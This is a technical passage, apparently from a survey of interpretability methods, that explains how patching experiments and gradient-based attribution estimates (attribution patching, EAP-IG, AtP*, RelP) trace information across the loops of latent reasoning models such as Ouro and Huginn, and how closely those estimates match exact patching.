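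A similar test gave a much cleaner result on another task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped models to simulate a small machine. A table in the prompt shows how each input symbol changes the machine's state and what output it produces. The answer for the eighth symbol first becomes correct in loop eight, the answer for the ninth in loop nine, and so on.

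The team replaced the vector at position eight after loop eight with one from a donor prompt that had the same table but different earlier symbols. In all ten models tested, the states and outputs for the remaining 24 symbols then matched the donor's exactly for each of the 237 usable prompt pairs. The later positions followed the replacement vector rather than the original early symbols, which were still in the prompt.

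Zhou and colleagues also stopped updating each position as soon as its answer became readable. Final accuracy fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%, even in models whose training keeps answers readable for many more loops. Waiting four more loops before stopping the updates did no harm. The loop in which a probe or readout first finds a value at a position may therefore be too early to treat as the sender, because later positions still need what that position computes over the next few loops.

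### Why a narrow patch can fade in Ouro

An edit to one of Ouro's early loops may work at first and then lose its effect. Wang and Reid edited concepts that the answer depended on. For example, in a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, changing Japan to Egypt should change the answer from Tokyo to Cairo. They made these edits by changing the model's vectors along directions associated with the two concepts, at every token position and across a band of layers.

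Making the edit in loops two, three and four together changed 38% of answers as intended. Editing only loop two changed 21%, only loop three 29%, and only loop four 25%. The reasons for failure differed between loops. In failed trials with an edit in loop two, the intended answer typically rose to seventh among all tokens by the end of that loop. By loop four it had dropped to 44th, and the original answer ranked first again. With an edit in loop four, the original answer already ranked first when the loop began, and the intended answer rose no higher than 11th.

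This doesn't contradict the earlier point that replacing all of Ouro's vectors between loops must carry over completely, because Wang and Reid changed only one concept. They left the rest of the state intact, so later loops could use it to rebuild the original answer.

Deletion experiments support this explanation. Removing one concept's direction during loop two changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing the ten directions that best described each vector left only 6 of the 42 correct. Removing ten random directions in loops two to four left 37 correct. So the model relies on what it computes in loop two, and the first test was too narrow to detect this. The rule that an edit to Ouro must cover all remaining loops applies only to narrow edits.

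In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) found a related pattern when they added concept vectors to Ouro and asked it to name the concept. The model identified the concept mainly when they added the vector in the final loop. This tests whether the model can report a concept, but the model could still use a concept it can't report.

### Huginn recomputes its answer from the question

Huginn receives the question again at each iteration, so experimenters can change this input without directly altering the model's current state. Wang and Reid first reduced the question's signal to a quarter of its normal strength for just the last four of sixteen iterations, and the next token changed for all eight prompts. When they removed the signal completely from one iteration onward, the answer's typical rank fell from 11th to below 2,700th in a single iteration, and then to about chance.

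Weakening the signal may have broken the model, since Huginn never receives such a weak question in normal use, so replacing the question is a better test. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and switched to the other prompt's embedded question partway through. The model gave the new question's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the switch at iteration twelve. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one rose to nearly first place within about four.

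A concept can stay readable in Huginn from the second or third iteration to the last. The switch shows that the model keeps recomputing the answer from the question it receives, rather than carrying the answer over from earlier iterations.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to the starting vector at the last prompt position in Ouro and Huginn. Noise four times as large as the vector made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text, while Huginn was largely unaffected by noise fifty times as large. The effects differ because Ouro's starting vector contains part of the prompt, while Huginn's is already random noise.

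### Choosing senders and receivers across loops

For lookup tasks in Ouro, the queries at the final position are a good first choice of receiver, and the relevant facts in an earlier loop are natural senders. Reading the prediction at the end of the receiver's loop, as Mu and Wang did, prevents later loops from undoing the patch. Holding the patch in place through all remaining loops also prevents this, but it combines the effects of several loops.

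Huginn receives the question again at each iteration, and each of these inputs is a possible sender. If we patch the state instead, we also have to decide which question the later iterations receive. For both models, a head that matters in one loop is a reasonable candidate in the others, since Olszowiec and colleagues found that heads in the last looped layer largely keep their attention roles. But a head's queries can still change between loops, as the query transplants show, so we have to test each loop separately.

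None of the experiments above isolates a complete path from one loop to another, though some get closer than others:

| Experiment | What it isolates | What it still combines |
|---|---|---|
| query swap within Ouro's loop three | the queries at the final position | every layer and head |
| attention patterns in fine-tuned Ouro | where sixteen heads look | all routes through those heads |
| facts held at their loop-one state | keys or values of chosen lines | every position that reads them, in three loops |
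| donor vectors in the small models | one or two positions after one loop | every later route |
| concept edits in Ouro | a direction for one concept | all positions and many layers |
| question switch in Huginn | the question input, apart from the current state | every iteration after the switch |

Path patching could test whether Ouro reads Bob's box in loop two and uses it to build its queries in loop three. For the corrupted prompt, we would exchange Bob's and Alice's boxes, so that Bob has box B and the answer changes from blue to red. We would then

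1. run both prompts and save the keys and values from every loop;
2. process the final position of the corrupted prompt again, letting it read the clean keys and values of Bob's line in loop two only, and save the queries it forms in loop three;
3. run the corrupted prompt once more with those queries in loop three, and read the prediction at the end of that loop.

If the prediction changes from red to blue, information about Bob's box travelled along this path. The change couldn't come from a colour stored in Bob's line being copied straight into the answer, because the last run receives only the new queries. The query transplants don't show when information about the box first reaches the final position, but repeating the test with the clean line available in loop one instead would help show this.

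## Estimating path effects from gradients

The test with Bob's box checks one path that an experimenter has already thought of. Searching for unknown paths requires estimating the effect of every component and connection with little compute. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed computing these estimates from gradients, treating the model as linear near the run that receives the patch.

### A patch as a linear estimate

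Suppose we want to copy the clean value of a sender s into the corrupted run. Let M be the output measure, such as the logit of 39 minus the logit of 23. If only s changes and everything after it responds, M is a function of s, and a first-order Taylor expansion replaces that function with its tangent at the corrupted value:

M(s_clean) ≈ M(s_corr) + (s_clean − s_corr) · ∇M(s_corr)

The effect of the patch is the difference between the two values of M, so

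estimated effect = (s_clean − s_corr) · ∇M(s_corr)

The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. If a sender changes by 0.2 and −0.1 in two coordinates, and the gradient there is 3 and 5, the estimate is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted values, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every head, layer and position. After that, estimating the effect of each patch takes only one dot product.

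The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch. To corrupt a sender in the clean run, we use (s_corr − s_clean) and the clean run's gradient instead. The two directions can give different estimates. In the earlier three-step example, y rises by 2 for each unit of z₁ in the corrupted run and by 4 in the clean run. Since z₁ differs by 3 between the runs, the estimated total effects are 6 and 12, while the exact effect is 10.

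Gradient estimates don't work for some output measures. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that the KL divergence from a run's own output is zero before any patch and can't go lower. Its gradient there is therefore zero, and so is every estimate. Li and colleagues' arrows measure the divergence from the original output, so gradient estimates of all 15 entries in their matrix would be zero. Aswal and colleagues' recovery score doesn't have this problem when we restore values in a corrupted run, because that run's output already differs from the clean one.

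Estimates for heads in the same layer add up to the estimate for the layer's whole attention part, but estimates for successive latent steps overlap, as exact patches of whole steps do.

### The version for a connection

Syed and colleagues extended the method to connections and called it edge attribution patching. For a sender u and a receiver v,

estimated effect of u → v = (u_clean − u_corr) · (gradient of M at the input of v)

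This works because v's input is the residual stream, which is the sum of all earlier components' outputs. A change in u's output changes that sum by the same amount, so a single gradient at v's input can be used for all of v's senders. Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the residual stream that only v reads. The gradient at that copy includes only the effects that pass through v.

The estimate includes everything that happens after v, as in Wang and colleagues' exact procedure.

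A later latent step's input isn't always a plain sum, so to connect a head at one step with a head at the next, we have to include the derivative of CODI's projection network or of Ouro's normalization between loops.

The key-value cache also needs adjusting, since many later positions read the same entries. If we give each reader r its own copy of thought t's entries, the estimate for the cache connection is

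Σ over layers ℓ of Δk(t, ℓ) · ∇M at r's copy of k(t, ℓ) + Δv(t, ℓ) · ∇M at r's copy of v(t, ℓ)

where Δ is the clean value minus the corrupted one. The copies hold identical numbers, so the forward pass doesn't change, but the backward pass now keeps the readers apart. In a six-thought model, one backward pass then gives estimates for all 26 connections among the thoughts and the answer.

### Multiplying slopes along a longer path

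For a path from s through receivers r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, we multiply the slopes of the connections:

estimated effect = ∇M(rₙ) · Jₙ · … · J₂ · J₁ · (s_clean − s_corr)

Each J is a Jacobian, the matrix of slopes for one connection when everything else stays fixed. A Jacobian between two GPT-2 vectors of 768 numbers has 589,824 entries. The backward pass starts with the gradient at the answer and multiplies it by one Jacobian at a time without building the full matrix, so it only has to store a vector at each step.

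An ordinary backward pass doesn't follow one path, though. Wherever a value has several readers, it adds up what comes back from all of them. If G(t) is the gradient at step t, then

G(t) = Σ over connections t → r of (slope of t → r) · G(r)

This calculation is the same as the earlier path count, but with slopes in place of ones, so the gradient at thought one of a six-thought model is a sum over all 144 paths from there to the answer. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) likewise write the gradient at a component of an ordinary transformer as a sum over every set of later layers that a signal can pass through.

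To isolate one path, we stop the gradient at all the other connections, which keeps each value in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. In the three-step example, we would do this where z₁ feeds into z₃ and y, but not where it feeds into z₂. This leaves only the slope through z₂ and then z₃. Nanda describes a way to do this without rewriting the model, by running the same input again and overwriting an activation with its own saved value. The output stays the same, but the gradient can't pass through the saved value to the computation that produced it.

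For the path from thought two through thought four to the answer, we can again give each call its own cache. The call for thought four gets thought two's entries with their gradients attached, and the call for the answer gets thought four's entries with theirs. We stop the gradient at every other cache entry and at every fed-back vector. We again have to run CODI's closing marker separately, this time stopping the gradients through its cache.

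Gradients lose most of their speed advantage when split into single paths. One backward pass gives the sum of the 144 terms but not each term, so each path needs its own backward calculation through the thoughts on it. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. For the 232 paths between whole thoughts, exact patching therefore takes about as much compute as the gradient method, and it has no approximation error. Gradients become worthwhile for individual layers and heads, because one backward pass along a chosen route covers all of them within the route's thoughts.

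### Where to take the slope

The exact effect of the path through z₂ and then z₃ is 4. The slopes from z₂ to z₃ and from z₃ to y are always 2 and 1. The slope from z₁ to z₂ is 0 while z₁ is below 1, and 1 above that. The estimate therefore depends on the value of z₁ at which we take the gradient:

| Gradient taken | Average slope along the path | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| in the corrupted run, z₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
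| in the clean run, z₁ = 3 | 2 | 6 |
| in both runs, averaged | 1 | 3 |
| at five midpoints: 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| everywhere from 0 to 3 (the full integral) | 4/3 | 4 |

The full integral gives the right answer because the total change in a function equals the integral of its slope. Sampling a few points approximates this integral, and the result depends partly on where the points fall relative to the bend at 1. Three midpoints (0.5, 1.5 and 2.5) happen to give exactly 4.

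The estimate of 0 is the more harmful error. If we use gradients to choose which paths to patch exactly, an exact patch will correct the 6, but we would never patch a path with an estimate of 0. Kramár and colleagues designed their corrections around this asymmetry.

We could also start the linear approximation after the bend. We already know from the forward passes that z₂ changes by 2 between the two runs. Multiplying this change by the remaining slope of 2 gives 4, even with the corrupted run's gradient. This works less well in a real model, because the recorded change in a middle step includes the influence of everything before it, not only the sender's.

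### Averaging gradients between the two inputs

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply this kind of averaging to connections. They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It targets the case in which a gradient is zero at one end although the output changes substantially on the way to the other. The score for corrupting the connection u → v is

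(u_corr − u_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇M at the input of v, for k = 1, …, m

where the model runs each time on a blend of the two inputs, x_corr + (k/m)(x_clean − x_corr). Here x stands for the token embeddings, since words themselves can't be blended. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. Their last sample is always the clean input, so in the three-step example they would take slopes at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and the estimated size of the effect would be 4.8 instead of 3.6. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies the method to a language model with a different, recurrent architecture. It includes both ends and finds that five to ten samples are usually enough.

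EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable, because the divergence from the clean output has a nonzero gradient at the blended inputs.

When two signals multiply, even the full integral doesn't reproduce an exact patch. Suppose again that the last line of the example is y = z₃ · z₁:

| Path | Restored alone, exact | Corrupted alone, exact | Full integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ → y | 0 | 21 | 8.5 |
| z₁ → z₃ → y | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
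| z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → y | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| sum | 0 | 42 | 21 |

Integrated gradients are as much a way of dividing an effect among paths as a way of estimating the effect of a patch. Here the scores sum to the total effect of 21, but no single score matches what we would measure by patching that path in either direction.

In a latent reasoning model, each blended question produces a new set of thoughts. A blend of the embeddings for 3 and 6 may not represent any number, and the slopes would then come from a run in which the model isn't doing arithmetic. Hanna and colleagues compare their method with a variant that blends internal activations instead of input embeddings. This variant needs a separate set of runs for each part of the model that computes in parallel. With five samples each, GPT-2's 24 attention parts and MLPs would take 120 runs, and the 384 in an unrolled Ouro-2.6B would take 1,920.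 Blending six whole thoughts one at a time would take only 30 runs, so it is practical for Coconut and CODI.

### Correcting attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues' AtP\* adds two corrections to attribution patching. The first deals with attention weights close to 0 or 1, where the softmax is almost flat. If only one key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises. Suppose a patch raises that score from 6 below the combined level of all the others to 6 above it. The attention weight rises from about 0.002 to 0.998, but a linear estimate based on the starting slope of about 0.0025 predicts a rise of only 12 · 0.0025, or 0.03.

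Kramár and colleagues avoid this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from there on:

estimated effect of a query patch = (new attention weights − old attention weights) · ∇M at the attention weights

To correct the estimate for queries, we combine the queries of one run with the keys of the other and apply the softmax. A patched key affects every later position that attends to it, so the correction for keys adds up the changes at all of them. Together, the two corrections take less computation than two forward passes. They should be especially useful for Ouro, because Mu and Wang's query transplants had large effects.

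The second correction deals with opposing effects. Suppose a sender raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 11%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, and the sender looks a hundred times less important than it is.

To uncover such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. This removes all paths through the layer. They call the procedure GradDrop and combine the results as

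score = 1/(L − 1) · Σ over layers ℓ of |estimate without the paths through ℓ|

where L is the number of layers. In a twelve-layer model, dropping the layer with the opposing effect gives 10, dropping the sender's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is then 10.1/11, or about 0.9, so the sender stays on the list of candidates.

GradDrop is less useful for connections, because two opposing routes out of the same component are separate connections with opposite signs. Kramár and colleagues leave it out of the version they recommend for connections. For latent reasoning, GradDrop could use less compute by dropping whole latent steps. In Ouro, this would take four backward passes instead of one for each unrolled layer. Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

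### Holding parts of the model constant

Patching a whole vector causes another error when the vector is normalized. Normalization divides the vector by its length, so changing only the length has no effect on the output, and the slope in that direction is zero. Suppose a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both have length 1, so the normalized vector should become (0, 1). The gradient estimate instead predicts (1, 1), because the zero slope along the first coordinate leaves that coordinate at 1.

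If we treat the length as a constant in the backward pass, as Nanda suggests, the prediction is correct. In a simple geometric model, Kramár and colleagues found that this helps whenever the two vectors have the same length, and nearly always when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. It often makes the estimate worse when the vectors are close together. This approach therefore makes more sense for swapping a whole thought than for patching one head.

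Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, apply the same idea throughout the model. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the sender's change but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes an output score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer. In practice, this means running a backward pass with certain quantities held constant:

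| Part of the model | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|
| normalization | the factor that divides the vector |
| attention | the attention weights |
| activation function (GELU or SiLU) | the factor that multiplies the input |
| multiplicative gate | half of the product |

RelP's rule for activation functions is meant to correct misleading local slopes. GELU, the function in GPT-2's MLPs, can be written as x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) rises from 0 to 1. At x = −2 its slope is −0.085, because the function dips slightly below zero there. If a patch changes x from −2 to 2, the output rises by exactly 2, but the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.34. RelP uses Φ(−2), about 0.023, as the slope and predicts a rise of 0.09, which has the right sign but is far too small. RelP doesn't help in the three-step example either, because its constant factor for max(0, z₁ − 1) is the same as the gradient,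 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run.

The rule for attention has a more serious consequence for looped models. It treats the attention weights as constant, so a change in a query or key has no effect, and every path that enters a later head through its queries or keys gets a score of zero. RelP would miss the path from Bob's line in loop two to the final position's queries in loop three, however strong it was. Kramár and colleagues' attention correction is the better choice for such paths.

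### Scoring several components together

All these methods estimate the effect of each component or path separately, so they have trouble with redundancy. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2's circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John", where backup heads take over when the main heads that write the name fail. Patching the main heads as a group has a measured effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Holding sets of later components at their original values, so that they can't compensate, raises the main heads' effect to 1.16 and lowers the backups' to 0.60.

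JuntaLearner gives each component an adjustable score and repeatedly samples sets of components in proportion to those scores. It patches each set in a single run while holding a random selection of later components fixed. Gradient updates then raise the scores of components in influential sets. The sets shrink during training, which helps distinguish the components that matter from those that were only sampled alongside them.

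Here the gradient only guides the search, and the effects are measured with actual patches. The number of training runs doesn't grow with the number of candidates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested attention heads in ordinary language models, but the approach would suit Liang and Pan's two-hop model, where several thoughts seem to hold copies of s₂.

### Passes and memory

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output. For one pair of inputs, the methods compare as follows:

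| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| exact patch of every connection | 32,491, plus two to save values | none |
| attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five samples | 6 | 5 |
| attribution patching with the attention correction | 2, plus less than the cost of 2 more | 1 |
| AtP\* with both corrections | the same | up to 12 more |

The advantage grows with the number of patches. Nanda estimates that testing every head at every position on a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about 30,000 times less compute with gradients. For the pairs of heads in Ouro-1.4B, the passes for attribution patching would take less than two minutes, compared with about nine months for the exact search described earlier.

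The dot products for these 1.2 million pairs of heads add little computation. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, they take about 2.4 billion multiplications, which is fewer than the model uses to process one token. They can take up a large share of the computation if every neuron is a separate component, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

GradDrop scales poorly with the number of loops. In Ouro-2.6B, it would take 192 extra backward passes, though reusing intermediate results would cut the computation by about half.

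The main added requirement is memory. In normal use, a model can discard a layer's intermediate values, apart from the cache, once the next layer has them. A backward pass needs those values from every layer of every latent step. Continuous thoughts add little because each one adds only one position to the sequence. A 40-token prompt with six thoughts and two markers has 48 positions, and the thoughts take about as much memory as six more tokens would.

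Loops multiply the memory needed for the whole prompt. Ouro needs about four times as much as an ordinary model with the same number of layers, and Huginn with 32 iterations stores values for 132 layers. This is manageable for a short prompt. Storing one residual vector of 2,048 two-byte numbers for each of the 7,680 layer-and-position pairs in Ouro-2.6B takes about 31 megabytes in total. The other stored values, such as those inside the MLPs, may take many times that, and the total grows with prompt length and batch size.

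If memory runs out, we can save only the values that pass from one latent step to the next, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time with gradient tracking on. This manual form of gradient checkpointing adds roughly one forward pass of compute and makes it easier to track which step a hook is recording.

We also need the gradient with respect to each loop's activations, not the shared weights. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, show that a shared weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from all the loops, and that early and late contributions can cancel. Their method keeps these contributions separate to trace the influence of training examples. Storing the weight gradients for every loop would take too much memory, so they compress each loop's gradients during the backward pass, which cuts memory roughly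 a thousandfold in a GPT-2-sized model. Path estimates don't need this compression because activation gradients are much smaller.

### Gradients that are wrong without an error message

Software for generating text usually turns gradient tracking off to save memory. Suppose the model generates its six thoughts this way, and we turn tracking on only for the call that produces the answer. We can still get a plausible-looking gradient for every cache entry, but these gradients leave out every route that passes through another thought, because the software didn't record how the thoughts depend on one another. In the three-step example, this would be like treating z₂ and z₃ as constants, so the estimated effect of z₁ in the corrupted run would be 3, its direct effect, instead of 6.

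A small nudge can reveal this error. In the corrupted run, raising z₁ from 0 to 0.01 and recomputing everything raises y by 0.02, so the slope is 2. If the backward pass gives 1, some connections are missing. We can test a thought vector the same way by nudging it slightly toward its clean value and regenerating the later thoughts. Because the nudge is small, a mismatch points to a programming error rather than the model's curvature.

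Truncated backpropagation causes a similar problem in Huginn. If we keep the eight-iteration limit from training in a run of 32 iterations, the gradient for the state after iteration ten is exactly zero. The gradient for the embedded question counts only eight of the 32 places where the question enters, but this error is harder to notice because the gradient isn't zero.

A very small gradient at an early iteration can also be correct, because the effect of an early change may fade as Huginn's state settles. Tracking gradients through all 32 iterations on a few prompts would show whether a zero gradient comes from the model or from the cut-off.

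Low-precision arithmetic can also produce false zeros. If the effect of a change halved with every iteration, a gradient starting at 1 would shrink to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ after 24 iterations. That is the smallest positive number float16 can hold, so one more halving would turn it into zero. Multiplying M by a large constant before the backward pass prevents this, provided the gradients are divided by the same constant afterwards in higher precision.

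The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can hold much smaller numbers but stores fewer digits. Between 16 and 32, its values are 0.125 apart, so a path that adds 0.05 to a logit of 20 may appear to have no effect. This rounding affects exact patches too, so when a gradient estimate and an exact patch disagree, the error may be in the patch. Running both in 32-bit arithmetic takes more memory but largely removes the problem.

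## How closely gradient estimates match exact patching

Gradient estimates can agree with exact patches in one respect and disagree in another. Suppose four connections have exact effects of 10, 4, 1 and 0. Estimates of 5, 2, 0.5 and 0 rank them correctly but halve every effect. Estimates of 10, 0, 1 and 0 are right for three of the four and have a correlation of 0.91 with the exact effects, but they miss the connection with the second-largest effect.

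As we saw, the miss is the worse error if we only use the estimates to choose which connections to patch exactly.

Almost all the evidence on these three kinds of agreement (size, order and misses) comes from ordinary transformers.

### Early tests on ordinary transformers

Syed and colleagues compared estimates with exact patches for the connections of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects, a correlation of about 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which Syed and colleagues take to mean that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be.

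That conclusion may be too strong, because random scatter also flattens such a line. With a correlation of 0.52, we would expect a slope of about 0.53 if the estimates and the exact effects varied by nearly the same amount. But the estimates did exceed the exact effects for the outlying connections with the largest scores. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the signals on these connections from their clean to their corrupted values, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial rate of change predicted too large an effect.

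Even with this weak match, the estimates were good at finding circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand, so rough estimates can be enough to separate important connections from unimportant ones. The estimates did better than ACDC, an automated search that patches connections exactly, on the task with Mary and John and on another where GPT-2 has to name a later year than the one given. One version of ACDC did better on the documentation task. Running ACDC on only the connections the estimates had selected worked better than using the estimates alone.

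Kramár and colleagues focused on important components that the estimates miss. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by exact patching. Underestimates matter more under this measure, because they can move an important component thousands of places down the list, whereas an overestimate adds only one extra run. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than the alternatives they tried.

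The gradient estimates still missed some important components. When the 12-billion-parameter model was tested on naming a given city's country, many of the misses were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Recomputing the attention weights exactly removed most of these misses. Among individual neurons, the worst misses included two whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, so effects through other routes must have cancelled most of the direct effect. Such cancellation tended to be specific to one pair of prompts and mattered less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs.

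Hanna and colleagues tested whether averaging gradients over five blended inputs brings the estimates closer to exact patching. They used GPT-2 small on six tasks and got a mixed result:

| Agreement with exact patching | One gradient | Five averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| correlation between scores | lower on every task | above 0.8 on every task |
| order of all connections | closer | less close |
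| total size of the errors | large | large, and not consistently smaller |
| overlap among the top 50 connections | generally lower | generally higher |

The order of all 32,491 connections isn't very informative, because most of them hardly matter. Averaging helped with the few that do.

Hanna and colleagues also kept only the highest-scoring connections, replaced the signals on all the others with corrupted ones, and checked how much of the model's behaviour remained. When GPT-2 had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, the single-gradient estimates failed this test completely until the circuit had 1,000 connections, partly because they had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP. Missing one connection can therefore ruin an otherwise reasonable selection. On the task with Mary and John, exact scores quickly gave circuits that kept over 80% of the behaviour, while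 circuits from both kinds of gradient estimate levelled off at about 60%.

### Newer tests on larger models

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patches in models with up to nine billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest exact effects and calculated the average error of their estimates, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

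| Model | Mary or John | Later year | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

(Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens, so its 7% may not be comparable with the other results for that task.)

Errors vary a lot between tasks but aren't clearly larger in larger models. Part of the variation between tasks could come from how Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompts. They swapped names in the first task and inserted a random token, a less natural change, in the other two. The random token can't be the whole explanation, because recalling facts had much larger errors than choosing a year, and both tasks used one.

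Gradient estimates could rank components fairly well even when they gave poor effect sizes. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between estimates and exact effects was 0.72, the highest that Zhang and Wang report. At that correlation, the estimates put about 86% of all pairs of components in the right order. Yet the average error for the top five components was 52%. The lowest rank correlation was 0.35, for Pythia-410M, where about 68% of pairs were in the right order.

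The gradient estimates also missed some heads. In GPT-2, one head that helps detect the repeated name had the seventh-largest exact effect, but its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small and ranked 27th. A search that patched only the top 20 heads by estimated effect would have left it out.

To find where the errors come from, Zhang and Wang extended the linear approximation by one term:

exact effect − estimate = ½ · δᵀHδ + smaller terms

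Here δ is the change in the patched value, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how the slopes change. The curvature through the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the activation function at the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error therefore arises in the later layers' response to the patch. This is a concern for latent reasoning, because an early patch in Ouro-2.6B may pass through well over a hundred later layers.

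Adding the second-order term usually reduces the estimate's error. When Zhang and Wang applied it in five small steps, the error on the task with names fell from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual recall in Llama, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. Applying the term in a single step raised the error on the names task from 22% to 47% in Pythia-410M, because the change was too large even for a second-order approximation.

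Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components whose second-order term is large compared with the estimate. But calculating that term takes an extra backward pass for each component, while an exact patch takes only one forward pass. Patching a component exactly therefore takes less compute than checking it this way, and it leaves no approximation error.

### Benchmarks that score whole circuits

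The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a ranking of components or connections picks out a circuit, rather than how closely gradient estimates match exact patching. Its language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

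For each ranking, they keep the top 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model, and use corrupted signals for the rest. One score rewards circuits that recover more of the model's performance. The other measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, so it also penalizes circuits that do better.

Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts of the model to keep did best on the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies edge attribution patching and its variant that averages gradients as the two best attribution methods there. It also reports that relevance patching works well in their place on Llama 3.1.

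These results don't show that the estimates are accurate, because halving every estimate would leave their order and both scores unchanged. The benchmark does include one small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, so they can check directly which connections a method finds.

In a newer comparison, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored exact patching on the same basis as the gradient methods. They ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, then measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched the top heads and how much remained when they patched all the others. The averages below give extra weight to small circuits, and the best possible score is 1.

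| How the heads were ranked | Behaviour lost | Behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|
| exact effect, with its sign | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| one gradient, with its sign | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| averaged gradients, with their sign | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| exact effect, ignoring its sign | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| one gradient, ignoring its sign | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| averaged gradients, ignoring their sign | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Exact patching did better than both gradient methods, whether or not the ranking used signs. Ignoring the sign of the exact effects worsened the result on the first measure as much as replacing those effects with signed single-gradient estimates. Averaging gradients made the signed ranking worse on both measures, so the advantage that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 doesn't carry over to every model and scoring method.

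The gap between exact and estimated scores also varied by model. In GPT-2 small, signed single-gradient rankings were within a few hundredths of exact ones on nearly every task and measure. Exact patching of every head in Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes on the slowest task, so the estimates aren't always necessary for single heads in a model of this size.

### What repeated steps change

A latent reasoning model can store a value for many steps, and gradients are especially bad at detecting this. Suppose a loop updates a number z by the rule

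z → tanh(2z)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. The number settles near −0.96 or 0.96 and then stays there, so the loop stores the answer to one yes-or-no question. The clean run holds 0.96 and the corrupted run holds −0.96.

If we patch the clean value into the corrupted run, the loop keeps it. The exact effect on z is 1.92, no matter how many iterations follow. But the slope at the settled value is only 0.17, and the gradient estimate includes this factor once for every iteration:

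| Iterations after the patch | Exact effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 0.0088 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.0015 |

The loop corrects small disturbances, which makes its memory reliable but also makes the slope small. So in a loop like this, a more reliable memory has a smaller gradient. Taking the gradient in the clean run gives the same estimates because the slope is equally small there.

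Averaging gradients at only a few points between the two values doesn't solve the problem. After four iterations, almost all of the change in the output happens in a narrow range around z = 0. Five evenly spaced midpoints give an estimate of 6.15 because they include zero, where the slope is 16, while four midpoints miss zero and give 0.14. Kramár and colleagues' attention correction wouldn't help either, because it still uses gradients for all the later iterations.

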